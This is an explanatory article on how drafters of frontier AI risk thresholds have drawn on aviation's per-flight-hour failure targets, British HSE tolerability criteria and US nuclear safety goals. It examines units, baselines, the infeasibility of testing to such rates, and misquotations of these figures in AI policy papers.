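# Precedents from other industries cited in drafting frontier AI risk thresholds

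## What a risk threshold is and what it means to borrow one

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm that a regulator, a company or a society will accept. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants have worked with such limits for decades. Since 2023, the developers of frontier AI (general-purpose models at the leading edge of capability) and the governments that oversee them have also had to ask how much risk of a catastrophe is too much, for a technology with a very short accident record. Many who tried to answer pointed to the older industries.

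In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government announced that each company would publish a framework stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that threshold. Each company was to set this threshold itself, with input from governments and others. More than two years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that the Seoul commitments, the EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law SB 53 all recommend that developers assess large-scale risks but largely leave the method open.

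### Risk and the thresholds set on it

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as does ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writers of safety standards. ISO 31000, a standard for managers of any kind of organisation, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes gains as well as losses. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the Guide 51 definition for frontier AI because the main aim there is to protect human life. Under the broader definition, a company can set its limit by asking how much risk it can carry without endangering its own stability, a recognised technique that does not take into account how many outsiders might die.

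A risk threshold in the strict sense needs both a severity and a probability. The example AI writers cite most readily is from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, describes severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but attaches no probability to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore gives the policy 0% on the criterion of a fully quantitative risk tolerance.

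OpenAI and most of its competitors instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which extra safeguards, or a halt, become necessary. One of OpenAI's is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR counted capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. Developers use them because a capability is easier to measure than a risk is to estimate, as the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, explains in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). But a capability is only a proxy for risk. The danger from a model that can explain how to culture a pathogen also depends on who can use it, what those people want and what laboratory skills they already have. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability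 thresholds often leave out such factors.

The term also has no settled meaning. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, polled 166 experts and defined a capability threshold for them as a level of capability together with the mitigations adequate to it, while warning that other people mean the capability alone. They reserved "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations. They defined a threshold in general as a point above which additional mitigations become necessary. That makes it a trigger for action, whereas the aviation figure is an upper limit. A comparison between an AI threshold and an older one can therefore go wrong because the two are different kinds of threshold, even before their numbers are compared.

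Compute thresholds are cruder. They sort models by the compute used in training, which developers know in advance and outsiders can check. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that both the EU AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, used compute to identify models that needed closer oversight. A model's size does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is, so the Frontier Model Forum treats compute as a first filter at best.

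The wider term "risk acceptance criteria" covers any rule, numerical or not, for when someone may accept a risk. British safety law requires firms to reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, a rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Neither rule contains a figure. Of the 98 statements that Schuett and colleagues put to AI experts, the one that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative drew the largest share of neutral answers, 32.2%.

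### Harm to one person and harm to many

Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills one particular exposed person. Societal risk is the chance that a single event kills many people. An activity can be low on one measure and high on the other, so Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published guideline limits for both in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The individual limit for a member of the public who has a risk imposed on them is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. For societal risk, HSE proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

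Analysts usually draw societal risk as an F-N curve, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. HSE's criterion is a single point on this plot. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a later and now withdrawn note for inspectors of major chemical sites, extends the point into a line by assuming a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold increase in N therefore cuts the permitted frequency to a tenth, which gives the line F = 0.01/N.

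A hypothetical chemical plant sits beside a town of 10,000 people. Its one serious accident scenario is a gas release that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would kill everyone in the town.

| Deaths (N or more) | Highest tolerable frequency per year | Frequency at the works |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
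| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Each resident runs a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, a tenth of HSE's individual limit. The works also stays within the societal-risk line at 50 and 500 deaths, but exceeds it at 5,000 and, by a factor of ten, at 10,000. The harms in AI safety policies, with deaths in the thousands, are societal risks, so a drafter who borrowed only an individual-risk limit would miss most of what the policies are meant to prevent.

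### Units and baselines

The same level of safety can be expressed as very different numbers depending on the unit, so a tolerance is meaningful only with its unit. Aviation's limit of one in a billion is per flight-hour, so it is not necessarily a thousand times stricter than a limit of one in a million in another unit. If an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year, a failure exactly at the aviation limit has a yearly probability of 3,000 × 10⁻⁹, or 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 1 in 330,000 per aircraft-year. Across a fleet of 10,000 such aircraft, that comes to 3 in 100 per year, or one loss in roughly 33 years.

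Reactor engineers count in reactor-years, and a country with 50 reactors accumulates 50 of them every calendar year. Limits on individual risk are set per person per year. Even specialists can easily confuse these units. Ziosi and colleagues report the UK's nuclear limits as risks of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million "per plant-year", whereas HSE applies the same two numbers to the yearly chance that one exposed individual dies. A reader who took the plant-year version to mean the chance that a plant kills anyone at all would think the British rule far stricter than it is.

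AI has no settled unit for a risk threshold. "Per model release" is a natural candidate because AI companies tend to make safety decisions around releases, but it measures exposure poorly, since a model with a hundred users counts the same as one with hundreds of millions. The risk also adds up across releases. If an industry made twenty releases a year, a hypothetical ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per release would permit a risk of about 1 in 500 per year, which nobody would have chosen as an annual limit. Anyone who borrows a figure from another industry has to say whether it applies to one model, one company or all companies together, and over what period.

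Many AI developers avoid absolute figures and estimate marginal risk, the increase in risk that a model causes over a chosen baseline. The choice of baseline matters as much for these estimates as the choice of unit does for absolute figures. For its biological threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Other developers use their own previous model or a competitor's as the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in risk. For example, if a threshold allows each new model to add a tenth to the risk of the one before, ten models in a row can pass while multiplying the risk by about 2.6.

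Once a limit, a unit and a baseline are set, someone still has to show that a given system meets the limit. In several industries the developer or operator does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Schuett and colleagues list aviation, medical devices and defence software among the fields that require one. Operators of Britain's largest chemical sites must give the regulator a similar document, called a safety report, in which they demonstrate that they have reduced their risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A safety case can use a numerical threshold but doesn't have to.

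### Numbers, structures and words

When people speak of AI "borrowing" from nuclear power or aviation, they can mean quite different things. Borrowing a number is the most demanding, because the number comes with a unit, a method of estimation and a judgment that somebody once made about a particular hazard. HSE, for example, derived its figure of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. The risks from these installations came before Parliament, and ministers found them just tolerable after improvements. HSE itself cautions that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so an AI developer who wants to use it needs an argument for doing so.

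Drafters can also borrow a structure without its numbers. HSE sorts risks into three bands: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Biologists sort laboratories into four biosafety levels, which are grades of containment based on the danger of the organisms handled. Other regulators approve an activity in stages and ask for new evidence before each one. A company that ranks its models in ascending grades, with stronger safeguards at each, is using this kind of structure, and it doesn't need to estimate any probabilities to do so. Structures are therefore much easier to move between fields than numbers. But the evidence behind the old grades doesn't carry over to the new ones, because the company has to decide for itself what belongs in each.

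An author can also borrow vocabulary, such as "tolerable", a term from British safety regulation. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield's report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. In the document that followed, HSE remarked that this use of the word was new. HSE uses "tolerable" for a risk that people put up with for the sake of a benefit while the risk's owner keeps working to reduce it. A later author can borrow the word without the duty to keep reducing the risk, or can use it in its everyday sense without having heard of HSE.

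### Evidence of borrowing

Similar rules appear in different fields for many reasons, and claims that one came from another vary in how well they are supported. The best evidence is a text that names its precedent, though drafters sometimes name a precedent to distance themselves from it. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, cites aviation's limit per flight-hour without adopting the number, and explains that aviation regulators had empirical data and well-understood failure modes, which AI developers lack.

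The next kind of evidence is testimony from a drafter or official adviser who names the precedent in a paper, speech or hearing, although the rule itself does not mention it. This testimony is stronger the closer the person was to the drafting. Evidence that people involved in the drafting only had contact with another industry is weaker. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed thresholds with staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU AI Office at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, when the EU's code of practice was still in draft. People close to the code therefore heard the comparison, but the OECD's account does not show that any of them used it.

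The weakest evidence is a resemblance that no source attributes to borrowing. Ziosi and colleagues call marginal risk similar to the GAMAB principle in transport, but they do not report that any AI developer got the idea from the railways. Comparing something new with what already exists is an obvious idea, and two groups can reach it independently. The Seoul commitments and HSE's criteria both use the word "intolerable", but that alone does not show where the Seoul drafters found it.

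### The documents

METR dates the first company policy to September 2023. The main texts since then in which a precedent from another industry might appear are these:

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI and others follow with policies of their own.
- May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments, and 27 countries and the EU issue a ministerial statement.
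- June 2024: Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung publish an academic proposal, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.
- August and September 2024: California's legislature passes SB 1047, a bill on the largest models, and the governor vetoes it.
- November 2024 to July 2025: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes through three drafts to a final text.
- February 2025: Raman and colleagues publish their recommendations on intolerable risk.
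- 2025: Campos and colleagues, and separately Wisakanto and colleagues, adapt nuclear and aviation risk methods to AI.
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.

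## Aviation's one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures

The aviation limit quoted in work on AI risk applies to the systems on board large passenger aircraft, such as flight controls, hydraulics and electrical power. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must show that these systems comply with a regulation called section 25.1309. The current text, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires that each "catastrophic failure condition" be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all pitch control, regardless of which combination of failed parts causes it.

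The regulation gives no number. It defines an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operating life of all the aircraft of that type. The number comes from an advisory circular, a guidance document in which the agency describes one acceptable way to comply. In the current circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA equates "extremely improbable" with an average probability "on the order of" one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. A calculated result up to three times higher can still pass. The figure sits at the top of a scale on which the permitted probability falls as the severity rises:

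| Severity | Typical effect | Probability term | Permitted order of magnitude per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress or injuries among passengers | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

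Most AI papers that cite this target describe catastrophic failures as those that "would prevent continued safe flight and landing", a definition from an older circular, also called *System Design and Analysis* (1988). The FAA cancelled that circular in August 2024 but kept the one-in-a-billion figure. The new circular defines a catastrophic condition as one that would cause multiple fatalities and, in a note, includes failures that prevent safe flight and landing in the same class.

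The ban on single failures matters as much as the numerical target. With narrow exceptions, a manufacturer can't satisfy the FAA by showing that a critical part fails only once in ten billion hours. It has to assume that the part will fail and design the aircraft to survive. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) makes the general point that such strict deterministic requirements remain central to aircraft certification, alongside probabilities. The FAA also warns that a design that meets the numerical target may still fail to comply if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

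### How regulators arrived at the number

In an appendix to its 2024 circular, the FAA traces the figure to Britain and the certification of Concorde, which began in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents from any cause at about one per million flight-hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of these accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, so they concluded that all the systems on an aircraft together should cause no more than one severe accident per ten million flight-hours.

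At first the regulators applied this ceiling to the total and set no figure for an individual catastrophic condition. Manufacturers then had to analyse every hazard and show that the probabilities added up to less than the ceiling, which proved onerous and somewhat impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

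10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

The one-tenth in this calculation was a rough estimate, and the 100 was an assumption that made certification workable. The FAA adopted the resulting scale in its first circular on the subject in 1982 and kept the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures when it revised the circular in 1988 and 2024.

*Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the helicopter magazine *Vertical*, gives a slightly different history. It starts from about four accidents per million hours worldwide in the 1970s and attributes a tenth of them to aircraft systems, or about four per ten million hours. The target of one per ten million was therefore a deliberate improvement, whereas in the FAA's account the limit for systems matched the share of accidents that regulators already attributed to them. Both accounts reach the same number, but anyone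 borrowing it as a standard of acceptable risk would want to know whether it was meant to improve on the existing accident rate or to match it.

Both versions apply the figure to a single failure condition. An aircraft with 100 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would suffer a catastrophic system failure once in ten million flight-hours. The hypothetical fleet of 10,000 airliners would then lose three aircraft a year, compared with one in about 33 years from a single condition. The limit is the same whether a failure would kill two people or four hundred. It also doesn't cover the nine-tenths of severe accidents that the British regulators attributed to causes other than system failures. The FAA says that its quantitative values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

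### How AI writers have quoted it

In June 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI cited the 1988 circular as an example of a risk threshold from another industry. They correctly gave the unit as a probability per flight-hour, but they wrote "failure conditions" in the plural, so a reader can't tell whether the limit applies to each condition or to all of them together.

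The same paper argues that the fewer scenarios a threshold covers, the stricter it should be, because it covers a smaller part of the total risk. Its example is the American rule for rocket launches, which once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, and now sets a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for the three combined. The aviation figure also comes from dividing a total limit, but into a hundred parts instead of three.

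The OECD repeated Koessler and colleagues' sentence, crediting them, under the heading "Beware the analogy" in its account of the session on thresholds that it held with the UK AI Security Institute in Paris. Ziosi and colleagues took the sentence from the same paper in April 2026, still citing the 1988 circular, which the FAA had cancelled twenty months earlier. Elsewhere they do mention, as an example of a safety goal, that no single failure should cause loss of life.

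*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, states that the FAA limits "catastrophic accidents" to less than one per billion flight hours, which it converts to one event per 114,155 plane-years. This turns a limit on one failure condition into a limit on all catastrophic accidents. When all hundred conditions are counted, the ceiling for aircraft systems is one event per 1,142 plane-years. The conversion also assumes that aircraft fly continuously, because it divides a billion flight hours by the 8,760 hours in a year. Henry Papadatos repeated the claim and the conversion in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary on the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

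The target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours cannot be the accepted rate for all accidents, because accidents happen far more often than that. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), an early paper on auditing AI systems, gives a worldwide rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights. If a flight lasts two hours on average, that is one accident per four million hours, or 250 per billion hours.

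The mistake does little damage to the arguments in which it occurs, because neither depends on the exact number. Campos and colleagues used the figure to argue that regulators, rather than individual companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable. Papadatos used it to argue that future regulation should work towards explicit limits, while granting that such limits are still hard to define for AI. But the mistake would mislead anyone who wanted to hold AI to aviation's actual standard, because the misquoted figure is a hundred times stricter than the ceiling the British regulators chose for aircraft systems.

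Other papers changed the unit from flight hours. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* gives the limit "per use hour" for critical aerospace systems. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives it "per working hour" for a safety-critical function such as flight control. None of these passages turns the rate into deaths per hour. Hours of use and hours of flight are nearly the same for an aircraft, but an AI model has only hours of use, so the looser wording makes the figure look directly transferable to AI.

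### The same number applied to an AI service

Suppose people use a chatbot for a total of a billion hours a day, or 365 billion hours a year, and its developer adopts a limit of one in a billion per hour of use for each way the system could cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that the developer makes twenty releases a year and considers applying the one-in-a-billion limit to each release instead.

| Unit of the limit | Exposure per year | Permitted catastrophes per year, one failure condition | Permitted catastrophes per year, 100 failure conditions |
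|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of use | 365 billion hours | 365 | 36,500 |
| Model release | 20 releases | 0.00000002 (one in 50 million years) | 0.000002 (one in 500,000 years) |

The first version permits a catastrophe every day from a single cause. No developer could produce evidence of meeting the second, which is stricter by a factor of about 18 billion. Either could appear in a policy document as "the aviation standard". Holding the same service to one expected catastrophe in a thousand years would require a limit of roughly 3 in 10¹⁵ per hour of use.

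The hourly figure works for airliners partly because their total exposure is much smaller. The fleet of 10,000 aircraft flies 30 million hours a year, about a twelve-thousandth of the chatbot's total. Deaths from the loss of one aircraft are also limited to roughly the people on board and those beneath it, whereas AI companies' policies address events that kill thousands.

Neither unit suits every danger from AI. An hourly rate makes sense for harms that can arise anew in each conversation, such as a wrong answer in a medical emergency. The theft of a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned, is closer to a one-off risk that comes with creating the model, and it hardly depends on how many hours honest customers use the model.

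### Why testing cannot confirm such a rate

Even with the right unit, someone would have to show that a system meets the limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA worked out what this would take for flight software. They first treated the program as a black box, which testers feed with inputs until it fails. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is ten billion hours. A tester running one copy can expect to wait about 1.14 million years for a single failure. With ten copies, about as many as budgets for such expensive systems allow, the wait is 114,155 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. One failure is too few for a reliable estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

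Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could extrapolate from the rate at which a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one experiment they used, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. For a system that processes ten inputs a second, the mission target requires a chance of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, programmers would reach it after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing. They allowed one exception: if a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected test takes 1.3 years. This doesn't cover flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

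Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different route. If an assessor has no strong prior beliefs about a program and sees it run for a thousand hours without failure, it has only about an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. To be confident that it will run for a billion hours, the assessor would need to have seen it run for roughly a billion already, or to have very strong evidence of another kind. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

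The FAA had already accepted much of this. In its 1988 circular, it said that its probability methods generally do not apply directly to software, because nobody can feasibly assess how many errors remain after design and testing. It referred manufacturers to DO-178, a separate standard for developing and checking code. The aviation figure was therefore never a measured failure rate for software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI model.

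Unlike NASA, a large AI company can run a very large number of copies at once. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure. The hypothetical chatbot would accumulate them in three days. But the inference is valid only if future use resembles past use, and someone seeking help with a weapon does not behave like a random customer. They can keep rephrasing a request until something works. The tester also has to detect any failures, and a company may not learn for years that its model helped somebody prepare an attack, by which time it will have replaced the model several times. If the hours come from public use, the test also exposes the public to the risk it is supposed to measure.

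Levy and Perl nevertheless propose aviation-style certification for AI systems. A public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure for a stated range of conditions, and a statistical tool would then calculate an upper bound on the system's actual rate. The tool makes small random changes to an input, records the neural network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer, and fits a normal distribution to the results to estimate the chance of an error. In a validation exercise, its estimates came within 1% of exact counts on networks of 300 neurons, but this does not establish whether an estimate near one in a billion would be accurate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal distribution does not fit every domain, and they exclude deliberate attacks. Random variation in the input is a large part of the problem in their main example, an automatic braking system, but a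 much smaller part in the misuse of a frontier model.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, draws a more cautious conclusion from another FAA rule, which caps the expected number of casualties from a launch at 1 in 10,000. It says it is hardly reasonable to expect similar precision for frontier AI.

### Service history and stable designs

In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues that tests and calculations could never have established the reliability of jetliners in advance. Experts know they are reliable, he says, because the aircraft have flown for an enormous number of hours, investigators have studied the crashes, and manufacturers have changed their designs slowly. A new airliner resembles its predecessors so closely that their safety record is good evidence of its reliability. Nuclear reactors are far fewer and more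 varied, so in Downer's view a similar calculation about a reactor deserves much less trust.

The FAA's guidance supports much of this account. For a simple system that resembles one already in service, the FAA lets a manufacturer use the older system's record to identify and classify possible failures. The agency says it has kept the Concorde numbers because the safety achieved in service has remained acceptable. But in its 1988 circular, it warned that experience without a given single failure, however extensive, "can never be enough" to show that the failure is extremely improbable.

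The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 show how a long safety record can mislead. The 737 family had flown since the 1960s, but the record of earlier models was no evidence about the flight-control software Boeing had added to the MAX, which could push the nose down on the reading of one faulty sensor.

Downer's argument is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to set an aviation-style numerical risk target for AI. The most popular models soon accumulate more hours of use than airliners do in years, but each major release can do things its predecessor could not, and safety policies are most concerned with these new abilities. To get the kind of evidence aviation has, an AI company would need to change its models slowly enough for experience with one to apply to the next.

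### What an untestable target can still do

Nobody can test a design against the target, but engineers can still use it to decide where to add safeguards, because they can divide it among parts whose failure rates they can estimate. The FAA gives the example of a catastrophe that requires two failures, one of which may lie hidden for many flights. If the hidden failure is present no more than one-thousandth of the time, the other may occur up to once in a million flight-hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the second part fails ten times as often, the manufacturer must cut the time the hidden failure is present to a tenth, for instance by adding a monitor that detects it sooner.

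For complex systems and software, the FAA also asks for more rigorous checks on requirements, design and code during development where a malfunction would do more harm. It accepts that testing such systems exhaustively may be impossible. An AI developer could similarly use a target to decide how many safeguards a dangerous capability needs and how much evidence to demand for each.

Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for common causes of failure, such as a fire that destroys two channels or a design error they share. Butler and Finelli found independence especially hard to justify for software, where separately written versions of a program may fail on the same inputs. AI safeguards have the same weakness. If a model's training and a separate filter each miss one dangerous request in a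 thousand, together they miss one in a million only if their misses are independent, and an attacker looks for requests that defeat both.

The FAA exempts some cabin evacuation equipment from its probability rule because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds of the relevant failures. It instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. An AI regulator could also take this approach where it has no sound way to estimate a probability.

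## Reactor safety goals and the nuclear comparison

Like the FAA with evacuation equipment today, American nuclear regulators at first required particular design features because they could not calculate the odds of a serious accident. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 obliged them to provide "adequate protection" to the public but did not define the term. They made pessimistic assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents, demanded several layers of defence, and relied on containment buildings and distance from towns if those layers failed. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over this system in the mid-1970s, nobody had yet put a figure on the remaining risk, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

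### Starr and the risks people already accept

One way to choose a figure is to look at the risks people already run. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, tried this in a 1969 article in *Science*. He compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with their benefits, and treated the historical balance between the two as evidence of what society would accept. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when someone else imposes them.

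The method, known as revealed preference, uses death rates to infer what risks people accept, but people may have put up with those risks because they didn't know about them or had no alternative. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), a commentary on Starr's results, mentions psychometric surveys as another way to find out what risks people will accept.

By 1981 Starr was at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US utilities. *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) suggested an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, about the level of the routine risks people normally accept. Designers would aim for a much lower target, leaving a margin for errors in their estimates. Starr also wanted the plant's neighbours to receive compensating benefits, which the operator would count as a running cost.

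The abstract of Starr's paper gives the lower target as "10⁻⁸ (0.1 deaths/yr/million)", but these figures differ by a factor of ten, since 10⁻⁸ per person is 0.01 deaths per million people and 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷. The abstract also describes the target as about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. The likelier figure is 10⁻⁸, because it fits that description if the natural risk is one in a million per year, a common round figure at the time. For 10⁻⁷ to fit, the natural risk would have to be one in 100,000. The NRC's history and a 2025 paper on AI by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West both repeat the two figures without comment.

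### Estimating an accident from its parts

A target for rare accidents is of little use unless someone can estimate how often they will happen. The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in October 1975, supplied a method called probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. Analysts draw an event tree, which starts with a disturbance and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. To find the probability that a safeguard fails, they draw a fault tree, which starts with that failure and works back to its possible causes.

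Suppose that a hypothetical reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators to power the cooling pumps, and each fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 2,500. But they share a fuel supply, and contaminated fuel disables both one time in 1,000. The fault tree adds these two routes to failure: 0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014. The event tree then multiplies along the branch on which everything goes wrong:

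| Event | Chance at this step | Frequency of the sequence so far, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power is lost | 1 in 20 per year | 5 in 100 |
| Both generators fail | 1.4 in 1,000 | 7 in 100,000 |
| The crew fails to restore cooling in time, and the fuel is badly damaged | 1 in 10 | 7 in 1 million |
| The containment building fails | 1 in 10 | 7 in 10 million |

The third line is this sequence's contribution to the core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's fuel is badly damaged. In a full assessment, analysts add up the contributions of every sequence they can think of. About fourteen sequences that each contributed this much would bring the total to 1 in 10,000.

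A sequence that nobody thinks of adds zero to the estimate. An analyst who overlooked the contaminated fuel would therefore get 2 in a million for the third line, three and a half times too low, and could not detect the mistake from the arithmetic.

Critics of the 1975 study focused on this kind of uncertainty. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 an NRC-appointed review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident damaged the industry's safety claims but helped the method's reputation, because the study had identified small leaks and operator errors as major sources of risk, and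 both contributed to the accident.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, made a related complaint about later assessments of individual plants. The analysts who made them assumed that plants always complied with safety requirements, though inspectors reported more than a thousand violations a year. They also assumed that designs had no flaws, that ageing did no damage and that pressure vessels could not fail. Such an assessment describes the plant as designed, which may be safer than the plant as built and run.

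In 1987 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a statutory panel of independent experts, conceded that risk assessment was limited by poor data, imperfect understanding of the physics and "inevitable incompleteness". But it argued that regulators would make more balanced decisions with risk estimates than without them.

### How the NRC chose its goals

Several figures for acceptable accident frequency had been proposed before Three Mile Island. In 1973 government staff suggested that serious accidents, defined by radiation dose, should occur less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1976 the advisory committee proposed the same frequency for an accident with consequences like those of a mid-sized jet airliner crash. Nuclear experts had therefore already used aviation for comparison, though for the severity of an accident rather than its probability.

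After Three Mile Island, the committee drafted a fuller set of trial goals, which it sent to the NRC in October 1980. Each had an upper limit and a lower target, as in Starr's scheme. For deaths among the wider public, the committee used coal as its benchmark. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large power station. It proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity and a target below two. It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so a single accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000.

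The NRC held two workshops with industry, public interest groups and academics, published a proposal in 1982, and tried out a revised version for two years before adopting a final policy in August 1986. Its two general goals are that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. It gave the goals numerical form in two health objectives:

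- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* converts the first objective, on early deaths, into a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million. This implies that Americans' ordinary risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000. Later industry guidance uses 2 in a million for cancer. The early-death figure is 200 times lower than Starr's upper bound and, if he meant 10⁻⁸, 50 times higher than his lower target.

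The NRC considered 0.1% low enough that people could live near a plant without special concern. It added that a risk above this level would not necessarily be significant, so exceeding the objective does not by itself make a risk unacceptable.

Some of the NRC's omissions matter more for AI than its numerical objectives. Neither health objective limits societal risk. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective does not depend on how many people are affected. The NRC also dropped the extra weight for large accidents from the final policy. In 1983 it had excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it saw no basis for measuring such risks, though it intended to keep them very low by other means. Someone drafting AI risk thresholds who borrowed the objectives would therefore have no figure for deliberate misuse.

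### The 1-in-10,000 benchmark

The nuclear figure that AI writers quote most often is a core-melt likelihood of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is not one of the two health objectives. The 1982 and 1983 texts stated that the likelihood of a large-scale core melt should normally be below this figure, but the NRC dropped it from the 1986 policy. In 1990 the commissioners brought it back, calling it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention. According to an NRC policy paper from the 1990s, the advisory committee later urged them to make it a fundamental goal. They never did, and as of August 2025 the policy statement had not changed since 1986.

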